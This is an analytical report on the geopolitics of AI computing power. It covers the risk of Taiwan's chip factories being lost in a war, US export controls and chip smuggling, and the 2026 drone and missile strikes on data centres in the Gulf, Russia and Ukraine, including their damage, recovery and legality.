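More American factories are coming, though slowly. In July 2026 TSMC added $100 billion to its American plans, probably for four more plants making chips at 2 nanometres and below (Fortune, 2026). The total is now $265 billion, but TSMC has no timeline for spending it, according to AP's *Trump highlights jobs tied to AI boom in Arizona*. The company has told Taiwanese officials that it is short of water and workers in Arizona and has trouble getting visas for foreign staff (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's Arizona project proceeds well but faces water, labor challenges*, 2026). The Trump administration wants American factories to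 meet 40 percent of the country's demand for advanced chips by the end of Trump's term, but Taiwan's government has called a shift of that size impossible.

The market researcher IDC expects contract chipmaking capacity to grow by 8.4 percent a year in the United States and 2.8 percent a year in Taiwan between 2025 and 2029, according to SemiMedia. That means total growth of about 38 percent and 12 percent over the four years, but Taiwan starts from a much larger base. Japan's capacity should grow faster still, and TSMC plans to make more advanced chips at its new Japanese plant than it first intended, according to Semafor.

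China can't buy the lithography machines needed for the newest chipmaking processes. But by 2023 its largest chipmaker, SMIC, was making 7-nanometre chips by exposing each wafer several times on older machines. This method is slower and spoils more chips, so it gives China a supply of its own but not one that can replace Taiwan's.

### Why a captured factory might not run

To make an advanced chip, a factory coats a wafer with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist, projects a pattern onto it, and etches or deposits material where the pattern allows. It repeats this cycle dozens of times over several months. The finest patterns require ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, and the photoresist comes mostly from Japan. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, pointed out in UnHerd's *How America can win the Chip Wars* (2023) that no country can do all this alone. Taiwan needs software,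 tools and materials from the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea.

An invader who captured Taiwan's chip factories undamaged would still need foreign suppliers to keep delivering. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would leave the company's plants inoperable because they depend on constant contact with those suppliers for parts, chemicals and fault diagnosis. The dependence he described is real, though he also had an interest in discouraging an attack.

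An invader might cut Taiwan's cables to block ASML's reported remote shut-off, but that would also end the remote support the machines rely on. Withholding maintenance would work more slowly than a shut-off but would be much harder to prevent. American legislators already see maintenance as a means of pressure. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that one bill, the Match Act, would require companies such as ASML to get American permission to service restricted machines in China. An earlier version would have banned such servicing outright.

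The engineers might leave as well. According to Kumar, the United States has considered both evacuating them if China invades and sending troops to protect the factories. Many would probably stay, as workers under past occupations generally did. Those who stayed could keep some production going while stocks of chemicals and spare parts lasted, but they couldn't make a new ASML mirror or a batch of Japanese photoresist.

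The plants would still be worth something to China. Older production lines don't need extreme ultraviolet machines, and Chinese engineers could learn from taking apart the advanced machines. That might help China's own industry over several years, but it would not give China a steady supply of the best AI chips in time for the war.

### The silicon shield

The journalist Craig Addison popularised the term "silicon shield" around 2000. The argument is that an invasion would deprive China of chips it needs, and that other countries would help defend Taiwan because they depend heavily on its chips. The Taiwanese rule that keeps overseas factories a generation behind is partly meant to preserve other countries' reason to defend Taiwan.

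The best evidence for the shield is how much a war would cost China. The Institute for Economics and Peace, a think tank, estimates on its site Vision of Humanity that a Chinese blockade of Taiwan would cost the world $2.7 trillion. It expects global output to fall by 2.8 percent in the first year, China's by about 7 percent and Taiwan's by nearly 40 percent. Together, China and Taiwan would bear $1.6 trillion of the loss. China also takes more than half of Taiwan's chip exports.

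The institute estimates that a full-scale war would cost $10 trillion, but it doesn't explain who fights or for how long. Bloomberg Economics published the same estimate in January 2024, equal to about a tenth of the world's annual output, and explained its assumptions more fully. In its scenario, the world loses Taiwan's chips, fighting disrupts shipping in the region, sanctions and tariffs cut trade with China, and financial markets fall. Some of that damage would occur even if Taiwan made no chips, so the silicon shield can't account for the whole $10 trillion.

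Miller doubts that costs of this kind will reliably keep the peace. Leaders have often started wars because they thought the economic damage was worth it or underestimated it, and he gives Putin as an example. The long peace across the strait is also weak evidence for the shield, because China did not invade Taiwan in the decades before TSMC's founding in 1987 either. Something else must have deterred it then and may still be doing so.

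American efforts to bring chipmaking home could weaken the shield by giving the United States less reason to defend Taiwan. The Stimson Center reports that the administration's forceful approach has already reduced Taiwanese trust in the United States and made people doubt the shield. But the United States still has a great deal to lose, because it gets its newest AI chips from Taiwan and sends chips made at home there for packaging.

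### Whether the factories invite an invasion

Geopolitical Monitor, an international affairs commentary site, argues that the shield could instead become an incentive to invade if China becomes self-reliant while the rest of the world shuts it out of chip supply chains. A war that stopped Taiwan's factories would then hurt China less than before, but would hurt its rivals as much as ever. The Institute for Economics and Peace adds that control of the industry would give China unprecedented leverage over the world economy.

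The bluntest statement of this view by a Chinese official figure is a 2022 speech by Chen Wenling, chief economist of the China Center for International Economic Exchanges, a government-linked think tank. She argued that China should seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia, and she worried that TSMC was moving its factories to the United States. Her argument resembles Japan's reasoning after the 1941 oil embargo, which was to take the resource before it was out of reach. But this was one economist's speech, and there is no public evidence that the Chinese government adopted the idea.

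China's handling of AI chip imports is evidence against the idea that it would invade Taiwan for chips. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, an AI chip one generation behind its Blackwell line, to approved Chinese companies. By November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not let them into mainland China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Beijing wants Chinese companies to use Chinese processors. A government desperate enough to invade for foreign AI chips would be unlikely to keep these out. Beijing might treat more advanced chips differently, though.

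Denying chips to the United States is a more plausible motive for China to attack Taiwan than capturing the factories. If the factories stopped, American companies would lose most of their supply of new AI chips, while China would keep its own inferior ones. China's position relative to the United States might then improve even as both became poorer, and this would be true even if no captured machine worked. But China could stop the factories with missiles or a blockade, without invading, and either would risk a war with a nuclear-armed power. Chinese leaders would have to care more about their place in the AI race than about avoiding the deep recession that a blockade alone would probably cause.

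### The Broken Nest proposal

*Broken Nest: Deterring China from Invading Taiwan* (2021), a paper by Jared McKinney and Peter Harris in the US Army War College journal *Parameters*, proposed that Washington and Taipei make clear in advance that they would destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded, so that China could not capture them. The title comes from a Chinese saying that no egg stays whole under a fallen nest. The paper argued that the United States could no longer count on defeating an invasion without unacceptable losses, and should therefore stop relying on a threat of war between great powers.

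The advantage of such a threat is that a defender can carry it out even while losing the war. McKinney and Harris also saw that Beijing might not believe the threat, so they suggested an automatic mechanism that would destroy the factories once an invasion was confirmed.

The weak point of the threat to destroy the factories is that China might not believe it. Once Chinese troops had landed, carrying it out would do enormous harm to the United States, Japan and Taiwan itself, so their leaders would be tempted to wait. An automatic mechanism would destroy the factories without waiting for their decision, but Taiwan would have to let somebody prepare its most important company's plants for demolition in peacetime. Its government has shown no interest in doing so. In 2023, after an American congressman raised the idea of blowing up TSMC, Taiwan's defence minister said his forces would not tolerate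 it.

Taiwan's intelligence chief, Chen Ming-tong, objected in 2022 that demolition was unnecessary because TSMC's plants couldn't produce chips without foreign components. If he was right, suppliers could disable the plants by withholding those components. Demolition would still keep China from using the older production lines and studying the machines, but that is a smaller benefit than the proposal promises.

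The threat to destroy the factories would most deter an invader that wanted to use them. It would be counterproductive against an invader that wanted to keep chips from America, because carrying it out would achieve the invader's aim. An invader that wanted Taiwan for reasons of nationhood would see the destruction of the factories as one more loss in a war that was already very damaging.

### Aims older than the chip industry

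Miller thinks China's leaders are mainly in the last of these groups. He told UnHerd that they know Taiwan makes a lot of chips, but that they talk about the island in terms of the rejuvenation of the Chinese nation. History supports him. China shelled islands held by Taiwan in 1954 and again in August 1958, shortly before an engineer in Texas demonstrated the first chip. It fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan in 1995 and 1996, when TSMC was still a fairly small company.

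Official Chinese statements fit this account. The Anti-Secession Law of 2005 permits "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes, if major events occur that would lead to secession, or if the possibilities for peaceful reunification are exhausted. None of these conditions is economic. Beijing has also said it intends to achieve reunification by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic.

Geopolitical Monitor cites American intelligence sources who estimate that an invasion could come by 2027. The press often treats that year as a deadline, which overstates what US officials have said in public. William Burns, then CIA director, said in February 2023 that Xi Jinping had ordered his armed forces to be ready to invade by 2027, but that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade. China rehearsed an encirclement of Taiwan in 2023 and held further exercises in 2025. These preparations are evidence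 of capability and intent to coerce, but they reveal little about the role of chips. In March 2023, Miller gave a 20 percent chance of a major military standoff around Taiwan within five years.

This position has the best evidence of the four. Governments don't always publish their reasons for fighting, but Beijing's claim to Taiwan has hardly changed while the island's economy went from farming to the world's most advanced manufacturing. A Chinese invasion would most likely not be a war over compute, but it could destroy more of the world's future compute than any deliberate strike on a data centre, even if neither side aimed at the factories.

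But an old motive doesn't explain why a government would act in one year rather than another. Chips could affect the timing by changing what China would lose or how hard the United States would fight.

### Export controls and smuggling

Export controls let countries compete for computing power without fighting. Since 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. The rules also apply to foreign companies that use American technology, so they cover much of TSMC's output. Chinese companies can respond by designing their own chips, smuggling in foreign ones or renting computing power abroad. Washington has tried to close each of these routes, though it has sometimes decided to allow sales.

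In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to review sales of chips like the H200 to China and Macau case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) capped shipments of each product there at half of those to American users, and required that making the chips not take factory capacity away from American customers. Buyers had to screen who used the chips, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test them. The American government also collected a 25 percent tariff.

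*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May BIS had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by then, but some did later. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed data-centre products to China for the quarter ending in October. On 17 November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped those shipments but gave no reason.

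By then BIS had also moved to restrict rented computing power. Its new rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". BIS calculates this score by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H200 scores nearly 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Meta used more than 20 times as many chips to train Llama 3.

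The rule can apply to chips already installed if their owner starts renting them to Chinese customers. It also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because companies there might pass the chips on. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for buyers headquartered in the United States. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures but did not specify any, according to The Vanguard's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

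By 4 December, leaders in Congress had agreed to add three bills that would strengthen export controls to the annual defence act, though none was yet law. Eastland reports that the AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad, and the Match Act would tighten the limits on chipmaking machines.

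The reason for tracking is that smugglers evade the existing controls. On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded to a Senate committee that computers containing Nvidia chips had reached China illegally. He blamed a long supply chain and denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted anything, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). In November the Commerce Department had blacklisted Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer based in Singapore, and six other companies in the region. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is still investigating.

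Nobody has published a reliable count of smuggled chips. Miller had expected that smuggling enough of them to fill a large data centre would be hard to hide, since such buildings are visible from space. But satellite images don't show who is renting the machines inside a building in Malaysia, which is why data-centre owners are asked about their customers under the November rule.

### Whether export controls make war less likely

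Supporters argue that the controls weaken China's military, because a country with fewer good chips will train worse models. A Chinese army that doubted its chances would be less likely to attack. Miller said in 2023 that it would take five or ten years to judge whether the controls had worked.

The controls may have little effect on the battlefield, because a drone can run a finished model on a cheap chip. Geopolitical Monitor also argues that the controls have pushed China into building its own supply chain, which would outlast them. If Chinese leaders came to believe that the gap would keep widening, they would have a reason to fight before it widened further. This is the commitment problem from the bargaining model, though less urgent than Japan's in 1941.

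Critics of the export controls worry that they give China less to lose from a war over Taiwan. TSMC's factories there make nearly all of Nvidia's AI chips. If China can't buy those chips, destroying the factories would do little harm to its AI companies but would badly hurt their American competitors.

This holds for AI chips but much less for the economy as a whole. China still takes more than half of Taiwan's chip exports, and many of those chips go into phones and computers that Chinese factories assemble and sell abroad. Losing those chips would put many people out of work. The export controls have therefore left most of China's stake in place but removed the part that matters most for an AI race. Lifting the controls would not fully restore that part, because Beijing has itself been keeping out Nvidia's H200 chips.

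## Attacks on data centres in the wars of 2026

Iran, the United States, Russia and Ukraine all attacked data centres in 2026, but none is known to have tried to capture one. Every attack took place within a war that had begun for reasons other than computing power. The attacks provide the first substantial evidence of how much such strikes destroy and how long the damage lasts.

### The Gulf, March to July

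Before sunrise on 1 March, a day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI. Amazon first reported only that objects had hit a site in the Emirates and started a fire, according to the internet company Cloudflare's record of outages. In a later statement, quoted by Fortune (2026), Amazon said that a drone had landed near the Bahrain site. Iranian state media said that Iran had targeted that site. Iran therefore damaged three Amazon data centres but hit only two directly, although it is usually said to have struck all three.

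Banking apps and business services failed in the Emirates and beyond, and Amazon urged customers to move their work to other parts of the world. Iran's Revolutionary Guards then announced on 11 March that they would attack 29 offices and data centres of American companies, including Microsoft, Google and Oracle, according to Truthdig's *Bombs Over Big Tech*. On 31 March they named 18 companies and threatened to destroy one data centre for every "terrorist" act in Iran, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported. Iranian media claimed a strike on an Oracle data centre in Dubai two days later, which the Dubai authorities denied.

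Iran carried out only a small part of these threats. By early August the two sides had attacked at least five data centres in the Gulf region, according to WTOP's *Los centros de datos de IA se han convertido en blancos fáciles* (2026), a Spanish version of a CNN report. The total includes one in Iran that CNN says the United States hit, though Israel was also bombing Iran. This is presumably the Tehran bank's data centre that the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix, also citing CNN, lists among the five.

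On 21 July Iranian missiles hit Amazon's site in Bahrain again. CNN traces the continuing outage there to an "initial attack" on 30 April, but Amazon had already reported damage in March. Either CNN's date is wrong or Iran attacked the site at least once more between March and July. Phoenix's report that the site came under attack several times fits the second explanation.

### Whether Iran was first

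Iran was the first country to attack data centres, as many reports said, but only in a narrow sense. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), more carefully describes the March strikes as the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres of this kind. CNN made the broader claim that physical attacks on data centres were unique to 2026.

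In February 2022, four years before Iran's attacks, a Russian missile destroyed the Ukrainian government's reserve data centre in Kyiv, according to RTVI's *«Скорбная Data»*, a Russian-language chronicle of the attacks on Ukraine. Iran appears to have been the first to hit a large commercial cloud. The difference matters because a commercial cloud serves thousands of customers who have nothing to do with the war.

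The 2022 strike also contradicts a claim by a Russian pro-war blogger quoted in the Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow*. The blogger wrote that data centres had been an informal red line between Russia and Ukraine until Moscow crossed it in September 2026. If such a line existed, it covered only commercial sites.

### Russia and Ukraine, September to December

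Russia's systematic campaign began on 15 September with a drone attack on BeMobile, a commercial data centre in Kyiv with room for 400 server cabinets. Firms renting space there had brief outages, then moved most of their services to backup sites. Russia hit another large centre, De Novo, two days later. On 20 September, after reports that BeMobile had dealt with the damage, the Russian defence ministry announced that its forces had struck BeMobile again.

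The attacks of 23 September were the first that many Ukrainians noticed, because about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv had internet problems. The next day Russia hit Parkovy, reputedly the country's largest data centre. On 25 September two strikes a few hours apart wrecked the premises of the provider Cosmonova, which said its data centre would not reopen. Several television channels went off the air.

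Counts of the damage vary. *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that at least six Ukrainian data centres had been damaged by the end of September. The Indian broadcaster Aaj Tak says that Russia hit the facilities of 14 operators in 12 days. Both counts may be right, since several operators can rent space in one building and the larger count may include telephone exchanges and offices.

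Russia's defence ministry gave a military reason for most of these targets. According to the Russian technology site CNews, it described one Kyiv site, New-Telco, as a key exchange point for the Ukrainian defence ministry's internet traffic, and another, United DC, as the international link of Ukraine's secret services. Aaj Tak reports that the ministry also called the campaign a "forced digital detox", which sounds more like an effort to make life unpleasant for civilians.

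Ukraine replied by attacking much larger buildings. On the night of 7 October its drones hit a data centre in Sasovo, south-east of Moscow, owned by Yandex, which runs Russia's leading search engine as well as taxis, deliveries, payments and a cloud service with about 64,000 customers. Drones struck Yandex's Kaluga site on 9 October and its Vladimir site on the night of 10 October. In four days, the strikes completely shut down two of the company's six data centres, Sasovo and Vladimir, and Kaluga lost part of its infrastructure. Antoniuk puts the combined capacity of the three at about 115 megawatts of electrical power, the usual measure of a data centre's size.

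On 14 October Ukraine hit a data centre that Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank, was building in Balakovo on the Volga, and on 18 October it hit one near St Petersburg that serves the social network VKontakte. TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* also lists a Federal Tax Service facility among the targets hit. It was probably in Nizhny Novgorod, the only one of the six regions where none of the other five strikes took place.

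President Zelensky described the Yandex strikes as retaliation, saying, "We always respond in kind." Russia continued its attacks, and on the night of 18 October a ballistic missile destroyed the Kyiv data centre of the provider Datagroup, which said it could not repair the equipment but kept its services going from backup sites. On 2 December Russian drones hit a data centre in Dnipro, causing an unknown amount of damage. Moscow said the Ukrainian army used the site to process intelligence reports and satellite images.

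### How a small warhead stops a large building

A conventional data centre can cover around 9,000 square metres, and one built for AI can be much bigger, so a single drone destroys only a small part of it. Yet the Associated Press's *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026) describes data centres as even softer targets than oil refineries, because a fairly light load of explosives can do lasting damage.

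Every server in a data centre depends on the same few supporting systems. Electricity reaches the servers through transformers, switches and batteries, and a hit on any of these can leave thousands of undamaged machines without power. Servers also turn almost all their electricity into heat. If the cooling fails, they overheat unless operators switch them off within minutes. Mint's *Decoded* makes the same point about power and cooling, and adds that replacement parts can be expensive and hard to find.

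Fire does more harm than the explosion, and fighting the fire can do harm too. Amazon said that the March strikes structurally damaged its buildings and interrupted their power, and that water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage in some cases.

Smoke was probably the biggest problem at Yandex, according to four computing specialists who spoke to T-invariant, a Russian-language science outlet, for an article that Meduza (2026) republished. Yandex saves electricity by cooling its servers with outside air, which fans draw through filters and blow across the racks. When part of the building burns, the same fans can pull in soot and ash and spread them to machines that the flames never reach.

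Soot is mostly carbon, which conducts electricity. The metal lines on a server's circuit board are so close together that a few particles can connect them and cause a short circuit. Other products of the fire corrode the metal more slowly. A server can therefore look intact and still be ruined, so technicians have to clean and test each one before anybody can rely on it. How much soot got through the filters depends on their condition, which outsiders can't know.

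The same specialists said liquid cooling would have offered more protection. Yandex had announced in the summer that it was starting to install such a system, but they doubted that it had finished. Their account is physically sound and a reasonable guess about the damage, but none of them is reported to have inspected the machines.

Cloud companies expect some sites to fail, so they keep copies of data and services at several sites close enough together to stay synchronised. This protects customers as long as failures are independent, as fires and power cuts usually are, but an attacker can deliberately hit several sites. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, blames the severity of Amazon's outage on simultaneous damage to more than one site, which the standard arrangements could not handle. Associated Press reports that Yandex had held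 drills for the loss of one data centre out of six, and then had three out of action at once.

### What the strikes destroyed

In mid-September, more than six months after the first attack, Amazon said it was "unable to restore access to the resources and data" held only at two of the damaged Gulf sites. Most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or copying data they could still reach. Those who lost the most had presumably kept all their data in one place.

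On 10 November, Yandex said it had restored access to about 97 percent of the cloud customers' data affected by the strikes, and that the other 3 percent of that data was permanently lost, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Even a loss of that size can be serious for a small firm if it includes the only copy of its accounts.

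The Moscow Times also writes that the facilities hit in October made up about 11 percent of Russia's data-centre capacity. The figure comes from its 12 October article, published before the attacks on Sberbank and VKontakte, so it probably covers only the three Yandex sites. If their 115 megawatts are 11 percent, Russia's total capacity is a little over 1,000 megawatts. Ukraine must have put less than 11 percent out of action, because Kaluga, the largest of the three sites, kept part of its equipment.

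The disruption spread beyond Yandex's own apps. Some commercial courts postponed hearings, taxi drivers couldn't reach their passengers, and the Russian version of TikTok had problems. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centers, disrupting Russian apps and services* cites a Cloudflare finding that traffic from Russia's networks of automated propaganda accounts had moved to other hosts. Claims by some X users that the strikes had silenced these networks were therefore at least exaggerated.

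Yandex's three supercomputers matter most for AI. The company used all of them to develop AI models. Two, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, are at Sasovo, and the third, Galushkin, is at Vladimir. Chervonenkis is the most powerful supercomputer Russia has publicly disclosed, and it ranked 19th in the world before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. T-invariant's specialists believed all three were seriously damaged, but Yandex has not said whether any were.

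### Early forecasts and the recovery

In October most experts expected repairs to take months or years. Mikhail Klimarev, who heads a Russian group that campaigns for internet freedom, told the Associated Press that the strikes had put Russia "far behind in the AI race". He wasn't sure that Yandex could repair the damage in a year, or at all. T-invariant predicted months of cleaning and perhaps years of waiting for new Nvidia chips, and warned that Russia might fall behind Kazakhstan as early as November.

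By 11 November most of Yandex's services were working again, so the most pessimistic forecasts for its cloud business were wrong. Yandex had moved work to its remaining data centres and arranged for competitors to take some of its customers. The Moscow Times, citing Kommersant, reported that full repairs could take up to six months, which would mean the spring of 2027.

The forecasts about AI are harder to judge, because a company can restore its taxi app on ordinary servers but can't train a large model on them. Six months may be enough to rebuild a hall and its power supply, but Yandex can't legally replace the several thousand AI chips that were burnt or covered in soot. Both sides also have reasons to slant their accounts. Yandex wants to keep its customers, while many of those who predicted disaster oppose the Russian government, and none of them had access to the buildings.

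The loss may also matter less to the global AI race than to Yandex. The supercomputers use Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. If leading AI machines kept doubling in performance every nine months, as Pilz and colleagues found for the years up to 2025, they became about 70 times as powerful between the invasion and the strikes. Chervonenkis would by then have been a minor machine by American or Chinese standards. Before the strikes, Russia was already short of chips and electricity for AI and years behind both countries. The strikes probably took away a large part of its limited AI computing power.

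### Backups abroad and dispersal

Ukraine came through the attacks better than Russia, largely because it had stored copies of its data abroad. When a strike destroyed the Kyiv data centre used by the hosting company MiroHost, only about one customer in twenty suffered, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in Scientific American. MiroHost had already reserved enough computing power in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, which Russia can't bomb without attacking a member of NATO. Much of Ukraine's digital infrastructure also runs on Amazon's cloud, which can move a service to another country.

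Ukraine's network is also dispersed. Anatolii Frolenkov, who works for an internet exchange in Kyiv, told the Kyiv Independent that Russia would have to keep hitting a hundred places to be effective. Russia's is far more concentrated. Serhiy Petrenko, the former head of Yandex in Ukraine, estimates that about 80 percent of Russia's data centres are in or around Moscow, within range of Ukrainian drones. Tom's Hardware notes that Yandex has only a handful of large sites and that most other providers' sites are small.

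Russian law made this worse by requiring companies to store data in Russia, a policy meant to protect the country from foreign pressure. Klimarev expects the strikes to push businesses to rent computers in Europe and to push the government to relax its rules. By November companies were looking mainly at Kazakhstan and Belarus, and two industry sources told Kommersant that some had started to move. Belarus borders Ukraine, so Ukraine's reluctance to attack another country, rather than distance, would protect data centres there.

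These measures protect data and everyday services much better than they protect AI training. A company can cheaply keep a second copy of a customer database, but a second supercomputer costs about as much as the first, and few companies would leave one idle in case of a drone attack. Spreading the chips over many small sites is also difficult, because chips that train a model together have to exchange data constantly at very high speed. A country that wants to train large models has to accept that some of its data centres will be large, fixed targets, or build them where an enemy can't reach.

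### The Russian decree

Russia had little spare capacity to replace what it lost. TechRadar, citing Kommersant, reports that Moscow had only about 50 megawatts of unused data-centre capacity, less than half the size of the three Yandex sites. Customers already occupied nearly 90 percent of Russia's cloud resources.

Putin responded with a decree that obliges private data centres to reserve 10 percent of their capacity for Russian information services. Operators have 10 days to set it aside. The state doesn't take ownership of the capacity, and operators may keep using it until a government committee tells them to hand it over to a particular service. They must then do so within 24 hours.

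If every private operator could deliver its 10 percent, the reserve would be about as large as the share of capacity at the three Yandex sites. But the decree adds no computers, and nearly nine-tenths of the cloud is already in use. A government order would take almost all the free capacity, and at a full data centre it would force out paying customers. The decree lets the state decide which services keep running after the next attack, which helps tax collection and emergency services but hurts shops and small AI companies.

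On 10 October, between the second and third strikes, Yandex changed its terms of service so that it would not be liable for failures caused by drone attacks. It had also arranged for customers to move to competitors, including VK Cloud. VK also owns VKontakte, whose data centre Ukraine hit about a week later.

### Air defence, nets and shields

Air defence is the obvious way to protect data centres, but there is too little of it. Nick Reiners of the consultancy Eurasia Group told Associated Press that Russia doesn't have enough for such a large country. The same launchers are also needed to protect refineries, warehouses and military bases. After the strikes, Russia's digital minister said he was discussing with the army how to defend Yandex's sites. Zelensky's government had decided on 25 September to strengthen the protection of its own data centres.

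Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, told Scientific American that operators themselves could put shields around generators and ventilation units and hang nets or screens to obstruct aerial reconnaissance. These measures are cheap compared with missile defence, and the shields protect parts whose loss shuts down the whole building, but they won't stop a ballistic missile like the one that destroyed Datagroup's site.

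Radar, cameras and radio sensors can detect a drone, but a company usually can't do much to stop it. Aviation law generally forbids private firms to jam or shoot down aircraft without permission, and some newer drones have no radio link to jam. Most security standards for data centres deal with people trying to enter the building, according to Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

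### Whether a shared data centre is a lawful target

The law of war allows attacks only on military objectives. An object qualifies if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it, in the circumstances at the time, offers a definite military advantage. The rule is in the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Iran have not ratified that treaty, but lawyers widely accept the rule as binding on all states.

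Kubo Mačák, an expert on the law of war, told Politico that a data centre could qualify as a lawful target if it stores military intelligence or runs AI tools for an army, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia*. He said a site that merely hosts propaganda or automated social media accounts would not qualify.

A data centre that serves both an army and the public can therefore become a lawful target because of what the army does there. The attacker still has to take precautions to limit harm to civilians, and an attack is illegal if that harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The treaty lists deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects as harm, and lawyers disagree about whether lost data or a failed payment system counts as any of these. If it doesn't, an attacker could strike a shared data centre at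 night, kill nobody, disrupt millions of people's lives, and claim to have caused little harm.

Joseph Jarnecki of RUSI takes a stricter view, telling Politico that the Ukrainian strikes probably broke the law and that making such attacks routine would be dangerous as societies come to depend on digital services. O'Brien (2026), a historian of strategy, predicts in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War* that governments will now treat data centres as legitimate strategic targets. That prediction concerns what states will accept rather than what the law permits today. Mačák's test is the better guide to the law, and none of the attackers has publicly shown that it met that test.

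Iran argues that American forces depend on commercial clouds. That is true in general, and Amazon has a share of the Pentagon's $9 billion cloud contract. After the July attack, Iran justified hitting Bahrain again by saying that Amazon provides cloud services for American military intelligence. But the legal test applies to a particular building, not to the company that owns it. The Intercept (2026) found it unclear whether the Gulf sites had any military use, and Truthdig notes that the relevant military computing may have taken place outside the region. The Young Journalists Club, an Iranian state news outlet, concedes that military importance doesn't make every data centre a lawful target. It still concludes that Iran's strikes were justified because the sites supported American operations, a claim that Iran would need to prove.

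Russia's claims are more specific, since its defence ministry described the alleged military use of individual sites. If De Novo processed intelligence for the Ukrainian army, as the ministry says, it could well have been a military objective, but there is no public evidence beyond the ministry's statement. Russia would also have to show that the military advantage justified cutting off civilian internet connections and destroying other customers' equipment.

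Zelensky's stated reason for the strikes, retaliation, creates a legal problem for Ukraine because the Additional Protocol, which binds both Russia and Ukraine, forbids reprisals against civilian objects. Ukraine would need to show that Yandex's sites served the Russian military. Politico reported that the strikes were meant to disrupt military planning and communications, which could be a sufficient reason if the Russian military used the sites for those purposes. The Sberbank centre is a harder case because it wasn't operating yet. An object's intended future use can make it a military objective, but Ukraine would need evidence that the Russian army planned to use the centre.

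The American strike on the Tehran bank raises the same issue, since ordinary banking doesn't contribute to military action. The United States has long argued that an economic target can be lawful if it sustains the enemy's war effort. Most other states reject this, partly because almost any profitable business would then qualify, including American cloud companies.

### What each attacker wanted

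Iran mainly wanted to make the war expensive for its enemies. It couldn't match American air power, so it attacked the economies of countries that work with the United States, hitting refineries, tourist sites and data centres. Kommersant puts the value of a data centre with 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at more than $6 billion, far more than a drone costs. The Gulf states had committed over $2 trillion to AI-related investments with the United States. Helima Croft of RBC Capital Markets told CNN that the attacks undermined confidence in the region as a place to build AI. Iran said it also aimed to interrupt American targeting, but no public evidence shows that it succeeded.

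Russia's motive also looks mostly economic. Tetiana Trach of the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, told the Kyiv Independent that Moscow was looking for new ways to pressure Ukraine after Russia's 2026 offensives failed. The attacks fit a campaign that also targets power stations. Russia may also have had a second aim of cutting military communications, since several of the sites exchanged internet traffic and one defence ministry claim could be true even if others are not. Few of the buildings had anything to do with training AI.

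Ukraine wanted to deter Russia, or at least to retaliate. An unnamed senior official familiar with the operation told Politico that the Ukrainians wanted to show they could do the same, according to Antena 3's *De ce atacurile ucrainene asupra centrelor de date reprezintă o problemă gravă*. The operation has not deterred Russia so far, given the Russian attacks on Datagroup and Dnipro.

Some coverage described Ukraine's campaign as an attempt to hold back Russian AI. CNA's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions* (2026) made this claim about the Sberbank strike in its headline. The targets partly support this view, since two of the six sites that Ukraine hit contained supercomputers and the Sberbank site was due to house Russia's largest one from 2027. But supercomputers are usually in big data centres, so an attacker that simply picked the most valuable buildings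 within range would have hit them too. The strikes on Kaluga, VKontakte and the tax service fit an economic campaign better than one against AI.

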